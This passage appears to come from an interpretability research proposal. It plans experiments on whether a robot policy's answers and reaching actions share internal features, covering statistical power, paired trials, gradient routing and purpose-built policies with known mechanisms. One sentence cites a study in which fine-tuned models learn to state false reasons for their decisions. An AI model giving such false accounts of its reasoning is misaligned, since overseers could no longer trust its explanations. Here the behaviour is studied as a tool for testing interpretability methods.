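The main outcome should be which cup the gripper approaches first, with task success reported separately. *DeRail* (2026) found that a policy can make a recognisable attempt at a task and still fail, and can also succeed by accident. π0 and π0.5 completed about 7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes even without usable camera images.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of 200 normal episodes and 70% of 200 episodes with the answer directions erased. The 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

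10 ± 100 · 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 · 0.3 / 200) = 10 ± 8.4

The true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. With 20 episodes per condition, the margin of error grows to 27 points, and the same result could come from an edit that helps the robot. Even a test with 200 episodes per condition would fail to detect a real ten-point drop about a third of the time. Reducing that risk to one in five takes about 290 episodes per condition.

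A claim that the features are separate depends on the arm not responding to the edit, so small samples are especially misleading. If the arm never changes course in five rollouts, the edit might still redirect it up to 45% of the time. If success is 80% in both conditions with 200 episodes each, the true difference could still be as large as 8 points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points takes nearly 1,400 episodes per condition.

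The researchers can reduce the margin of error by running each scene twice, with and without the edit, using the same starting noise. Suppose the edit turns 30 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes over 200 such pairs. The drop is again 10 points, but the margin of error falls from 8.4 to 6.0 points.

Repeating the same scene adds less information than running the same number of trials on new scenes. Each average in the backbone experiments of *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* combines 416 swaps, but they come from 13 pairs of objects, with eight noise samples for each ordered pair of inputs. If the policy handles one object unusually, that will affect all of the object's repeats. The interval should therefore reflect the variation between objects and scenes, and adding new objects and scenes should take priority over adding repeats.

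### Policies with known internals

Even a large, well-controlled experiment could give the wrong answer if the method for finding directions is poor. The researchers should first test the method on policies whose internal arrangement they already know. They would build one policy that shares features between answers and actions and another that keeps them separate, with similar VQA scores and task success.

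Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a way to build the separate one. Their method is a more general form of the stop-gradient in gradient insulation. For an activation a and a mask m between 0 and 1, training uses

x = m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

The value of x is always a, but the training signal passes through only where the mask m is above 0. The mask can differ between examples, so web questions could train one half of the hidden state and robot demonstrations the other.

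Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses and rebuilds images of digits. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the compressed code and 5–9 to the other. A decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every lower digit. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the training signal for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The word whose unembedding vector best matched that dimension was "California", followed by related names such as "Oregon" and "Colorado", which they had not routed there. So the method can create a feature that is readable through the model's vocabulary, but it may be broader than intended.

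Routing limits which parts of the network each kind of data can train, but the action expert could still use the language half when the policy runs, so the builders would also have to block the expert's access to that half. Because a pretrained backbone already has language features throughout its hidden state, they would probably also have to add new dimensions for control or train a small policy from scratch.

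The shared policy needs a different method. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to match a simple causal model that the builders write first. Here, it could have one variable, the dirty cup's position, that determines both the answer and the reach. During training, the builders swap the part of the network's state chosen to represent that variable between two examples, and penalise any output that differs from the causal model's prediction. One swap has to change both outputs in a shared policy. The causal model for a separate policy would have two variables, and each swap would have to change only one output.

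This doesn't stop the rest of the network from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues found such effects even in networks that performed the task perfectly, so they added a second penalty for any change in the output when parts outside the planted mechanism are swapped. In a robot policy, the builders should apply that penalty only to pairs of scenes that differ in which cup is dirty, because the arm's position and other details have to keep affecting the movement.

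Gupta and colleagues used this method to build 86 small transformers with known mechanisms and compared several tools for finding them. One tool that relies on gradient estimates did poorly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses related training to produce different mechanisms for the same task. *Pando* (2026) comes closer to testing the gap between what a model says and what it does. It fine-tunes 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, and some of them also learn to state a false reason.

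These models all output text or other symbols, and applying the method to a robot policy with billions of parameters would be much harder. Success on purpose-built policies may not carry over to ordinary ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the readability of a purpose-built language model depends strongly on how it was trained, and that more realistic training often made it harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that logit lens results varied with how much general ability such a model had kept. A purpose-built policy that has lost its general ability could therefore make vocabulary projection look worse than it is.

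The builders should use several training recipes and discard any policy whose VQA score or task success falls well below the real policy's. They should also hide each policy's design from the people who run the test. If a coin toss decides whether each of ten policies has shared or separate features, someone who guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of classifying all ten correctly.
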